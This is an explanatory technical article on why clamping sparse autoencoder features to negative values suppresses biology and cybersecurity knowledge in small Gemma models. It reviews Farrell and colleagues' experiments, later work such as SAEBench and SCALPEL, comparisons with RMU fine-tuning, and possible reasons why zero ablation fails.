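# Why negative clamping of sparse autoencoder features suppresses knowledge in language models

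## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what clamping does to it

Negative clamping is a way to stop a language model from answering questions on a subject without retraining it. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and some features respond to one subject, such as viruses or natural selection. An experimenter picks features that respond to the unwanted subject and sets their values below zero wherever they become active. The model then fails many questions on that subject but still answers most others. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this on hazardous biology knowledge in two small Google models. They reported that setting features to zero, the more obvious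 way to delete a concept, was ineffective. It is still unclear why the value needs to be negative.

### From the residual stream to features

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final version.

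A single entry of the residual stream rarely corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each concept as its own direction in the vector space and fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

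An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Let h be the residual stream vector at one token position. The encoder, the part of the SAE that reads h, computes how strongly each feature is active:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b_enc is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that turns every negative input into zero. In the simplest SAEs σ leaves positive inputs alone (the function known as ReLU). A later variant, JumpReLU, also sets small positive inputs to zero. The result is a list of thousands or millions of activations, nearly all of them zero on any given token. The decoder multiplies each activation by a fixed direction and adds everything up, which gives an approximation of h. With the part that the approximation misses written as ε, the full decomposition is

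h = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

where f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its decoder vector, b is a constant offset and ε is the reconstruction error. In the notation of Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, every v_i has length 1, so f_i is also the distance by which the feature moves the reconstruction. Where an SAE's decoder vectors have other lengths, every edit described below scales with them.

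The SAE's training loss combines the squared length of ε with a penalty on active features. It doesn't specify which concepts to find, but the resulting features tend to be interpretable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. That is a good result for so few active features, but it leaves up to 35% of the variance in ε.

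Farrell and colleagues trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, an 18-layer model. They studied feature 9163, a typical biology feature that responds to text about evolution, selective pressure, mutation and adaptation. Its activation peaked at 10.88 over 176,000 tokens of biosecurity text and at 2.6 over the same amount of ordinary web text.

### The edit that clamping makes

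Clamping feature i to −c means replacing f_i with −c in the sum and leaving every other term as it was. Before the edit, h contains f_i v_i. Afterwards it contains −c v_i in the same place. The difference between the two gives the whole intervention:

h' = h − (f_i + c) v_i where f_i is positive

h' = h otherwise

Clamping the feature to −c removes its contribution f_i v_i in the SAE's reconstruction and adds a vector of length c in the opposite direction. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, is the case c = 0 and only removes the contribution. If f_i = 10 and c = 20, ablation moves the residual stream by 10 and the clamp moves it by 30, so two thirds of the clamp's edit is a vector that the model never produced.

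Negative scaling is a close relative. It multiplies the activation by a negative number, −m, so the edit has length (1 + m) f_i and grows with the activation. At f_i = 10, scaling by −2 and clamping with c = 20 come to the same thing. They differ a great deal when the feature is barely active:

| Intervention | New activation | Edit length if f_i = 1 | Edit length if f_i = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | 10 |
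| Negative scaling by −2 | −2 f_i | 3 | 30 |
| Negative clamping, c = 20 | −20 | 21 | 30 |

A fixed clamp therefore pushes almost as hard when a feature fires weakly as when it fires strongly, so harmless text that weakly activates a feature gets nearly the same treatment as a passage about pathogens that strongly activates it. Farrell and colleagues found that fixed clamping suppressed about as much knowledge as scaling and had fewer side effects, especially with several features at once, even though its effect on weak activations might be expected to cause more collateral damage. They also tried clamping each feature to a multiple of its own maximum activation, which adjusts the push to the feature's normal range.

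When several features are clamped, their edits add up, and the size of the total depends on the angles between the decoder vectors. Suppose ten selected features are active on one token and c = 20. The total edit has length 20 × √10, or about 63, if their decoder vectors are at right angles to each other, and 200 if they all point the same way. The value of c that a paper reports is therefore a poor guide to the intervention's strength without the number of active features, the angles between their decoder vectors and the normal size of the residual stream at that layer.

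### Where the method comes from

Templeton and colleagues introduced feature clamping to steer a model and to check what its features do. In their best-known case, they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also used negative values. One feature responded to errors in code, and when they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

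In that work, interesting effects typically required clamping a feature to values outside its observed range. The team suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, whereas in normal text several related features would be active together. At around 100 times the feature's observed maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Most of their experiments stayed between −10 and 10 times the maximum.

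Templeton and colleagues applied the clamp at every token position, whether or not the feature was active there. On a token where f_i = 0, this still adds −c v_i. For unlearning, Farrell and colleagues clamped only where f_i is positive, which confines the edit to places where the encoder has detected the subject. Later papers changed that condition. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the threshold slightly above zero because they found exact zeros to be rare in their SAE (a finding that is hard to reconcile with the sparsity that SAE training enforces). In a second version, they used the biology features only as a trigger and wrote the negative value to a different feature, whose label related to refusal. Muhamed and colleagues decided once per text whether to clamp. If the share of tokens with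 at least one selected feature active exceeded a threshold, they clamped all the selected features on every token of the text; otherwise they changed nothing.

### What happens to the reconstruction error

A clamp can be implemented in two ways, which differ in whether they preserve the reconstruction error ε. The first adds the vector −(f_i + c) v_i to h, which preserves ε because h already contains it. Templeton and colleagues used this method in their steering experiments, changing only the SAE's part of the activation. The second computes the feature activations, changes the chosen one, and puts the decoder's output into the residual stream in place of h, which discards ε. O'Brien describes this method in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*.

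Losing ε worsens the model's predictions even without clamping. Farrell and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, to test whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on its chat version. When they replaced the activation with its reconstruction, the next-token prediction loss on 409,000 tokens of web text rose by 0.863 for the base model, gemma-2-2b, and by 0.886 for the chat model, gemma-2-2b-it. The similar increases suggest that the SAE does work on both, but they also show how much ordinary language modelling depends on what the SAE misses. If an experiment replaces the activation with its reconstruction and then clamps a feature, any harm measured combines the effects of the replacement and the clamp.

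### Why a negative activation is unusual

The function σ never outputs a negative number, so the decoder received only zero or positive activations during training. The direction v_i was fitted to represent how much of the feature is present, with zero as the minimum, and nothing in the SAE's training gives a meaning to −20. The language model's later layers likewise learned to use activations in which feature 9163, for example, ranged from zero to about eleven, and no training example had the feature at −20.

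The residual stream can have a negative component along v_i in normal text, because directions overlap in superposition. The SAE never represents this component as a negative feature activation, because its encoder sets any negative value it computes to zero. Clamping the feature to a negative value therefore gives it a value the SAE cannot produce, but the resulting h may still be one the model could produce. A small push along −v_i may leave h within the model's ordinary range, while a large one may put it out of distribution, where it is unlike any activation from normal use. Which of these happens depends on c and has to be measured.

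### Unlearning and how researchers measure it

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Retraining a large model without the forget set would achieve this exactly but would take too much compute, so practical methods approximate it. Their forget and retain sets are also approximations, made up of text samples that represent the knowledge to suppress and the knowledge to keep. For biosecurity, the forget set is commonly a corpus of papers on bioweapon-related topics, and the retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Clamping is only loosely a form of unlearning, because it changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

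Clamping studies use these two sets mainly to choose features. Farrell and colleagues counted how often each feature was active on each set and discarded those active on more than a chosen share of retain-set tokens (1%, for instance). They ranked the rest by frequency on the forget set and took the top 10, 20 or 50. Their retain set, WikiText, contains little general biology, so features for harmless biology can pass the first step. Khoriaty and colleagues instead used a corpus of safe biology papers as the retain set, which should screen out more of these features.

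The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants and introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. A low score is therefore evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to assist an attacker. A high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives the current size as 3,668 questions, including 1,273 in the biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP, taking its forget set from the benchmark's own corpora and its retain set from WikiText.

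Guessing yields about 25% on four-option questions, and gemma-2b-it got 44% right (560 of 1,273), so a single correct answer is only weak evidence that it knows the material. Farrell and colleagues therefore tested each question with its options in all 24 orders and kept it only if the model chose the right answer every time. A model that always picks the first option is right in only 6 of the 24 orders, so it fails the test. For gemma-2b-it, 172 questions passed. Muhamed and colleagues applied the same filter to gemma-2-2b-it and kept 522. Because of the filter, the unmodified model scores 100% on the remaining questions, so 60% accuracy after clamping means that the model still correctly answers 60% of the questions it reliably knew.

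The filter removes questions the model answered correctly through luck or a bias toward a particular letter, but not those it can answer from clues in the options. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and when Farrell and colleagues showed gemma-2b-it only the options, it still answered 39 of the 172 questions that passed its filter correctly in every order. A lower score on those 39 could just as easily come from a lost ability to use such clues as from lost knowledge of biology.

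The same study measured side effects using unrelated questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the same 24-order filter. It also measured loss added, the increase in next-token prediction loss that the intervention causes, on 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text.

The usual point of comparison is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark. RMU changes the weights by fine-tuning. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as a sum of two terms. With s for the scaling coefficient, to keep it apart from the clamp value c, it reads

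L = E_forget ‖h_new(x) − s u‖² + α E_retain ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

Here h_new(x) is the activation at a chosen layer of the model being trained, averaged over the tokens of text x, and h_old(x) is the same average for a frozen copy of the original model. E is the average over texts in the forget or retain set, and u is a random unit vector fixed before training. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text towards the point s u. The second term, weighted by α, keeps activations on retain-set text where they were. Farrell and colleagues ran RMU with s at 100, 200 and 400.

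RMU and negative clamping both produce a large, fixed vector in the residual stream when the input concerns the unwanted subject. RMU's vector points in a random direction unrelated to biology, while clamping's points opposite to the decoder vector of a feature that responds to the subject.

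## Experiments that compare zero with negative values

The claim that a feature's value has to go below zero rests largely on one experiment by Farrell and colleagues, who tested one feature on one question. They cite it as evidence for one of their main findings: "Negative scaling of feature activations is necessary and zero ablating features is ineffective." In their abstract, they say only that the results suggest this.

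### Two models and two SAEs

Farrell and colleagues trained their SAE for gemma-2b-it on 120 million tokens of web text. They chose layer 9, halfway through the model, using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which layers an answer depends on. About 20 of the SAE's features are active on an average token. For gemma-2-2b-it, they used an existing layer 3 SAE of the same size from Gemma Scope, with about 59 features active per token.

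The comparison of zero with negative values comes from gemma-2b-it, while the main results with many features come from gemma-2-2b-it. Combining these results requires assuming that what held for one feature in the middle of gemma-2b-it also holds near the start of gemma-2-2b-it.

The paper also contains a misprint about the second model, gemma-2-2b-it. It lists the model as correctly answering 1522 of the 1273 WMDP-Bio questions in every option order, and gives the share as 13.5%, which is the figure for gemma-2b-it. Muhamed and colleagues counted 522 such questions for gemma-2-2b-it, or 41% of the total, so the printed number is probably 522 with a stray digit in front. The error has little effect on the reported accuracies, because they are shares of the questions the unmodified model got right. But it obscures the fact that gemma-2-2b-it reliably answered about three times as many questions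 correctly as gemma-2b-it.

### One feature and one question

For the single-feature test, Farrell and colleagues paired feature 9163 (natural selection and adaptation) with question 841 of WMDP-Bio. The question asks what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct answer, A, is that human activities exert selective pressure that makes bats more likely to carry resistant bacteria.

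They clamped the feature to values from 0 down to −200 and recorded the probability of each answer along with the side effects.

| Clamped value | Answer to question 841 | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 0.99 | No noticeable change |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change | Loss added very small |
| About −10 to −15 | A starts to fall and C rises in proportion | Loss added very small |
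| About −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 | Loss added very small |
| −20 to −200 | Roughly constant | No drop on MMLU down to −30; loss added grows by orders of magnitude but remains very low |

The answer barely changes until the clamp pushes the feature about as far below zero as its normal range extends above zero. Clamping to 0 already removes the feature's whole contribution, so if that removal caused the effect, most of the effect should have appeared there. In this case, at least, the added negative vector was the part of the edit that mattered.

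Zeroing could still have weakened the right answer while leaving its probability above 0.99. A drop from 0.9999 to 0.99 would be nearly invisible on a plot of probabilities, but it halves the log-odds, from about 9.2 to 4.6. Farrell and colleagues also plotted the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and they describe the logit for A as starting to fall in the same range, between −10 and −15. That makes a large hidden loss at zero less likely.

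Question 841 is also a favourable case for the clamp because feature 9163 is active mainly on the words of option A, the correct answer. The clamp acts only where the feature is active, so it changes the model's representation of A much more than its representation of the other three options. With the clamp, the model wrongly answered that captive bats are more susceptible to infections because of their lower resistance to antibiotics. It might have stopped choosing A because it lost the relevant biological knowledge, or because the clamp made the text of A seem wrong.

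Clamping a feature to a negative value also makes a longer edit than zeroing it. For feature 9163, the edit is at most 10.88 times the length of the feature's decoder vector at zero, and up to about 31 times at −20. Only the longer edit worked. Farrell and colleagues report no equally long edit in the positive direction, so the curve alone cannot separate the effect of a negative value from the effect of a large edit.

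### The control with randomly chosen features

To find out whether the choice of feature mattered, Farrell and colleagues repeated the test with other, randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. Some had no effect on the answer, while others changed it but had large side effects. Only the biology features suppressed the answer with little damage elsewhere.

This is useful evidence that clamping just any active feature to a negative value is not enough. However, the paper doesn't report how many features were tried or how large their effects were. It is also unclear why clamping the other features did so much damage. A feature picked at random from a multiple-choice prompt may respond to the question format or to common words, so clamping it would disturb much ordinary text on any subject. A stricter control would use features that fire as often and as strongly as feature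 9163 but respond to something other than biology. The control tests the choice of feature, so it provides no evidence on whether negative values work better than zero.

### Many features at once

Clamping one feature affects only a few questions, so Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features together in gemma-2-2b-it to cover more of WMDP-Bio. They chose the features by how often each fired on the forget and retain sets, and clamped them to −1, −10, −50 or −100.

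For a given drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy, using ten features added less loss on web text than using 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference on the unrelated MMLU questions. The team reports that fixed clamping had fewer side effects than scaling, but gives no figures for this.

The paper's experiments on multiple features did not include a run at zero. The run at −1 comes closest, since it removes only one decoder length more per feature than zeroing would, but the paper plots it without discussing it. The missing run is a significant gap because zeroing a single feature leaves every related feature in place, so the failure of that intervention is weak evidence about the effect of zeroing 50 features together.

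For gemma-2b-it the team chose features in a different way, by attribution. For each question they computed m, the logit of the correct answer minus the average logit of the three wrong ones, and gave each feature a score at each token position:

attribution_i = f_i (v_i · ∇m)

Here ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream at the SAE's layer. To a first approximation, the score is how much m would fall if feature i were set to zero. The researchers took the 20 features with the highest scores and clamped each to a negative value, settling on −20 after some experiments, to check whether the predicted answer changed. They then removed features that caused too many wrong answers on MMLU, followed by the roughly 3–5% that greatly increased loss without any further unlearning. On this model, attribution did slightly better than counting how often features fire. In some runs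 they chose the features on one part of the questions and tested them on the rest, which guards against picking features that only fit particular questions.

The procedure ranks features by the estimated effect of zeroing them, then selects among them by the measured effect of clamping them to −20. It never measures the effect of zeroing. Because every feature in the final set has passed a test at −20, a later comparison of zero with negative values on the same set would be biased towards negative values.

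### Side effects compared with RMU

Farrell and colleagues compared the many-feature clamp in gemma-2-2b-it with RMU fine-tuning. They varied RMU's scaling coefficient, the weight on its retain term (100, 300 and 500) and the layer (3, 7 and 11). Both methods lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to similar levels. Clamping reduced accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but appeared to add less loss on web text.

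The two measures of side effects therefore disagree. This is likely because most web text is not about biology and the clamp does nothing on tokens where no selected feature is active, which keeps the average over 50,000 tokens low. But a single badly placed edit can make the model answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the side effects of clamping were similar to or larger than those of RMU, and that SAEs or the intervention itself would have to improve considerably.

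After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25% before. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from a bias toward the letter A.

Muhamed and colleagues repeated the comparison on gemma-2-2b-it for biology and the cybersecurity part of WMDP, using much wider sweeps. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest WMDP accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy.

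| Method | Accuracy left on WMDP-Bio | Accuracy left on WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.22% | 52.73% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 88.00% |
| Clamping by Muhamed and colleagues | 29.64% | 26.74% |

RMU beats the original clamp on biology but does far worse than it on cybersecurity. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the poor cybersecurity result to the smaller cyber forget set. So the conclusion that clamping is no better than fine-tuning holds for biology but not for every subject. Their method, which decides once per text whether to clamp, does best on both. Its best setting for biology clamped 20 features to −500 on every token of a flagged text, while the best version of the original method clamped 5 features to −200.

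Part of the gain came from better feature selection. The features Muhamed and colleagues chose reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to a level 8% lower on average than the original features did, using the original token-by-token clamp at the same strengths, while MMLU accuracy was similar. They ranked features by average squared activation, so a feature that fires strongly counts for more than one that only fires often.

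### Later work starts from negative values

After 2024 the negative clamp became a standard procedure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), including Farrell and Lau, built it into *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. The unlearning test selects features and clamps them to negative values as in the original study. It varies the cut-off on the retain set, the number of features and the size of the negative value. The reported result is the lowest accuracy on WMDP-Bio among the settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99.

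Taking the minimum score over all the settings makes sense for ranking SAEs, because it compares them at their best settings. But it doesn't help in choosing between zero and negative values, because the minimum doesn't show how accuracy changes with the clamped value. A setting that suppressed nothing would not affect the final score.

*AbsTopK* (2025) reuses the same test, again with negative values, and subtracts the resulting accuracy from 1 so that a higher score means more unlearning. The paper concerns SAEs with bidirectional features, whose activations can be negative in normal use. Unlike in a standard SAE, a negative value can therefore represent its own concept, perhaps an opposite one. If negative clamping worked equally well in both kinds of SAE, that would count against the view that the clamp value has to be one the SAE never produced. However, the published test only ranks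 the SAEs by their best score.

Khoriaty and colleagues also adopted the negative clamp and report that their conditional version retains safe knowledge better than both RMU and the original clamp.

The sweeps by Muhamed and colleagues are the clearest example of experiments that leave out zero. They tried eight clamp strengths for their own method (10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500) and six for the original method, from 10 to 500, so the sweeps don't show what happens between 0 and −10. Under their own method, WMDP-Bio accuracy had already dropped sharply at 25 and hardly changed between 100 and 500. This fits the threshold that Farrell and colleagues saw between −10 and −20, although the values are not strictly comparable because the models, layers and number of clamped features differ.

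The omission is odd because Muhamed and colleagues justify their choice of features by the effect of setting them to zero. They define the influence of feature i on a dataset as the average change in the model's output distribution when its activation goes from its normal value to 0, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They assume that the output responds linearly to the feature and has Gaussian noise of fixed variance s². Setting f_i to zero then gives

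influence_i = (‖u_i‖² / 2s²) E[f_i²]

where u_i is the change in the output per unit of activation and E is the average over the dataset. They note that if the same model extends to negative values, clamping to −c replaces f_i² with (f_i + c)². For f_i = 10, that makes a clamp to −25 about 12 times as influential as zeroing, and a clamp to −500 about 2,600 times.

Muhamed and colleagues state the linear assumption only for activations between zero and the observed value. A clamp to −500 lies far outside that range, and there is no reason to expect the model's later layers to respond in proportion there. If they did, zeroing would have the same effect as clamping to −500, only much weaker, and a run at zero would have been an easy way to test this. The formula is a reasonable guide for finding features that matter on the forget set, but it doesn't explain why −500 works.

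### Strong negative values on unselective features

A negative value can also fail. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, tried to make models forget individual people instead of a whole subject. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They first fine-tuned small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on all the authors, and then tried to suppress what the models had learned about some of them. Their edit subtracts a multiple α of each selected feature's contribution:

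h' = h − α Σ f_i v_i

The edit changes each selected feature's activation from f_i to (1 − α) f_i, so α = 1 is zero ablation and α > 1 is negative scaling. The first tuning pass used α values of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The first value leaves the model unchanged and the others multiply the activations by −1, −3, −7, −15 and −31, so this pass skipped zero ablation. A finer search around the best of these values could reach values near α = 1, but the paper reports no separate result for α = 1.

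Each setting was judged by its margin, which is the average probability the model gave to correct answers about retained and held-out authors minus the probability it gave to correct answers about the authors it was meant to forget. The table shows the best margin each method reached during tuning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
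| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The standard SAE did badly, even though the search could make its features strongly negative, because those features were not selective enough. The five best features per author were on average only about 1.9 times as active on that author as on other text. Making such features more negative damages the knowledge that should be kept almost as much as the knowledge that should be removed.

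Zehavi and colleagues trace this partly to the way SAEs are trained. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components, one per concept, where concept j has an average squared length E_j and the SAE captures a share C_j of it. The reconstruction loss is then

L = Σ E_j (1 − C_j)

Capturing one more percentage point of a concept lowers the loss in proportion to E_j, so training favours large components, and facts about one author make up a small one. In a late layer of the Qwen model, the three main directions of background text had about 329 times the variance of the three main directions left in the forget set after removing the background ones. The formula is idealised and the leftover directions don't measure only the model's knowledge of an author, but the gap is large enough to make the argument plausible.

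In their remedy, SCALPEL, they first rewrite the facts about each author in many forms, using paraphrases, new question formats and translations into other languages and back. They then train an SAE so that tokens about the same author activate similar features, while background text activates different ones. The SAE has one block of features for shared structure and another for specific targets, and only features in the second block can be edited. The average selectivity of the top five features rises to 24.5, and SCALPEL becomes competitive with RMU.

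The subtraction was the same for both kinds of SAE, so the improvement must come from the features. How well a negative value works depends heavily on where the feature is active, and a failed intervention, including the failure at zero, may reflect poor features more than the wrong clamp value. The comparison is limited because the standard SAEs were small, with at most 8,192 features, and Zehavi and colleagues trained them on activations from the task itself. Gemma Scope's SAEs, which were trained on much broader text, might do better or worse.

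### How general the finding is

Of these experiments, only the test on feature 9163 gives a result at exactly zero alongside results at negative values.

| Experiment | Values tried | Result reported at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, one feature | 0 to −200 | No noticeable change on one question |
| Farrell and colleagues, 10 to 50 features | −1 to −100 | None |
| Muhamed and colleagues, both clamping methods | −10 to −500 | None |
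| Zehavi and colleagues, first pass of tuning | −1 to −31 times the activation | None |

Two groups independently found that negative clamping works on multiple-choice biology questions, so the evidence for it is good. The evidence that zeroing fails is thin because it comes from one feature and one question. It supports the conclusion that zeroing a single feature can leave a confident answer unchanged, but it doesn't establish that negative values are necessary.

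Clamping a topic's features to zero has also been enough to stop the chat version of Gemma 2 9B from giving opinions on religion and politics, as judged by another language model. Suppressing opinions is easier than suppressing a fact tested by a multiple-choice question, because a model can avoid giving an opinion while keeping everything it knows about the subject. The method also fed the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, which discards the reconstruction error. Zehavi and colleagues found that this replacement alone harmed their models, even with no features removed, so some of the suppression may come from the replacement rather than the zeros.

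A direct test would take little compute. It would use the 522 questions that gemma-2-2b-it reliably answers, select the features once without using any clamp, and measure accuracy with all of them set to 0 and then to several values between 0 and −25. It would also need positive values that move the residual stream just as far, because otherwise a difference in accuracy between 0 and −20 could be due to the size of the edit.

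## Why setting a feature to zero can leave the answer unchanged

When Farrell and colleagues zeroed feature 9163, they removed everything the SAE attributed to it, yet gemma-2b-it still gave the right answer with near certainty. The relevant information may have survived elsewhere in the activation, the edit may have weakened the answer without changing it, or later layers may have made up for the loss. Researchers have measured each effect in some network, but not on the biology features used for clamping, so these explanations of clamping remain conjectures.

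### What zeroing leaves along the feature's direction

Zero ablation leaves in place whatever else in the residual stream points along the feature's decoder vector. To see what remains, take the decomposition h = Σ f_j v_j + b + ε and project it onto v_i, assuming that v_i has length 1:

h · v_i = f_i + R_i

R_i = Σ_{j≠i} f_j (v_j · v_i) + b · v_i + ε · v_i

Ablation removes f_i and leaves R_i. Clamping to −c leaves R_i − c.

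Suppose f_i = 10, and two related features are active at 8 and 6, with directions that have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 with v_i. Ignoring b and ε, the projection onto v_i is 15.8. Setting f_i to zero leaves 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8, more than a third of the original. Clamping f_i at −5.8 would bring the projection to exactly zero, and any lower clamp makes the projection negative. At −20, it is −14.2.

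Most pairs of features overlap much less than in this example. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a mean cosine of 0.10 between features that each respond to a single word in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, and 0.02 between the other features. Small overlaps can still add up because many features are active at once, about 20 per token in Farrell and colleagues' SAE for gemma-2b-it. If the other 19 all had an activation of 5, they would contribute 1.9 at a cosine of 0.02 and 9.5 at 0.10. Cosines can also be negative, so R_i may be near zero or negative.

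The bias term is probably small for a rare subject. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained tiny SAEs on artificial data built from known concepts. The bias b absorbed part of any concept that had no feature of its own. A concept of length 1 that appeared on 20% of inputs contributed a component of length 0.2 to b. By the same arithmetic, a biology concept of length 10 that appears on 1% of tokens would contribute only 0.1.

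The error term can come from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the activations. If the encoder could choose f_i freely, the best positive value would satisfy ε · v_i = λ/2. The penalty therefore makes the SAE understate every active feature slightly, and the missing part stays in ε, which ablation doesn't change. Real encoders only approximate this optimum, and SAEs with other penalties may not behave this way.

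Even a clamp that brings the projection onto v_i to zero would leave much of the related content in place. The feature active at 8 has a cosine of 0.5 to v_i, so it also has a component of length 6.9 at right angles to v_i, which neither ablation nor clamping changes. If a later layer reads biology from a direction that only partly overlaps with v_i, the clamp has to be more negative to cancel the related features' contribution along that direction. For example, suppose the reading direction has a cosine of 0.5 to v_i, and cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 to the two related features, which are active at 8 and 6. They contribute 8 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.5 = 7.8 along it, and each unit of clamping subtracts only 0.5, so cancelling them requires a clamp at −15.6.

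The derivation holds for any SAE, but the size of R_i is an empirical matter. Farrell and colleagues don't report it for feature 9163.

### Why one concept can occupy several features

Feature splitting happens when a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports strong evidence of splitting in the Gemma Scope SAEs. The test uses a simple classifier that recognises a token's first letter from k SAE features. If increasing k from one to two makes the classifier much more accurate, the SAE has split the concept. This happened for the letter L but hardly at all for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

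*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes many features in large dictionaries as more selective versions of existing ones, and treats high cosines between decoder vectors as a sign of redundancy. If several such features represent natural selection, zeroing one leaves the others active, and the high cosines between their decoder vectors make R_i large. This splitting of one concept across several features is therefore the most direct support for the idea of a leftover signal.

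Absorption is a different fault, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that does not activate on "New York" or "Detroit" because those cities have their own features. The specific feature's decoder vector then also includes the general concept. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

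The general feature is already at zero on "New York", so setting it to zero has no effect there. A clamp that acts only where the feature is active also has no effect there. Absorption can explain why both edits miss some text about a subject, but not why a negative value works better than zero.

In hedging, an SAE with too few features to give each concept its own mixes correlated concepts into one feature, because doing so lowers the reconstruction loss. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single feature on several artificial datasets containing two concepts. In one dataset, the second concept appeared only alongside the first, and the feature included the second concept at about a quarter of the strength of the first.

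To look for hedging in real models, they added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how much further the old decoder vectors shifted along the new ones than they would by chance. On layer 12 of gemma-2-2b, every SAE from 128 to 65,536 features showed some hedging, and those with 4,096 or fewer showed far more. The SAEs that Farrell and colleagues clamped have about 16,000 features, so they probably hedge to some extent.

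A limit on the number of active features causes the same problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on artificial data with five concepts, of which two were present on average. An SAE with two active features per input learned the concepts correctly. With 1.8 active features, it mixed correlated concepts together, even when training started from the correct solution. On a larger dataset with 50 concepts and about 11 present at once, an SAE trained with only five active features had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88. Training to reduce this error therefore leads the SAE away from the correct features.

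In gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure of mixing rose sharply when SAEs had fewer than about 200 active features per token. Farrell and colleagues' SAEs averaged about 20 and 59. By this standard they are much too sparse, and each of their features probably blends correlated concepts. The comparison is loose because the SAEs differ in layer, dictionary size and training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also recommend their measure as only one signal among several.

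When features blend several concepts, zeroing one leaves behind the parts of the target concept that other features carry. But it also removes parts of the other concepts mixed into the zeroed feature, so it could do more damage than zeroing a feature that represents only one concept.

### A lead that hides small effects

A large lead can also hide the effect of zeroing. With two options, if the right answer leads by m logits, its probability is

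p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose the lead is 8 logits with the feature at zero and falls by 0.5 logits for every unit the clamp goes below zero. If the same slope holds above zero, the lead is 13 logits with the feature at its normal value of 10.

| Feature value | Lead of the right answer (logits) | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no edit) | 13 | 0.999998 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| −10 | 3 | 0.95 |
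| −16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −25 | −4.5 | 0.01 |

This illustration reproduces the shape of the published curve for feature 9163 but is not fitted to it. Zeroing the feature removes 5 of the 13 logits, but the probability drops by only about 0.0003. In this illustration, the decline continues steadily through zero, so a negative value works by pushing further in the same direction as ablation. The published logits are evidence against such a steady slope, though, because the right answer's logit stayed high until the clamp reached about −10.

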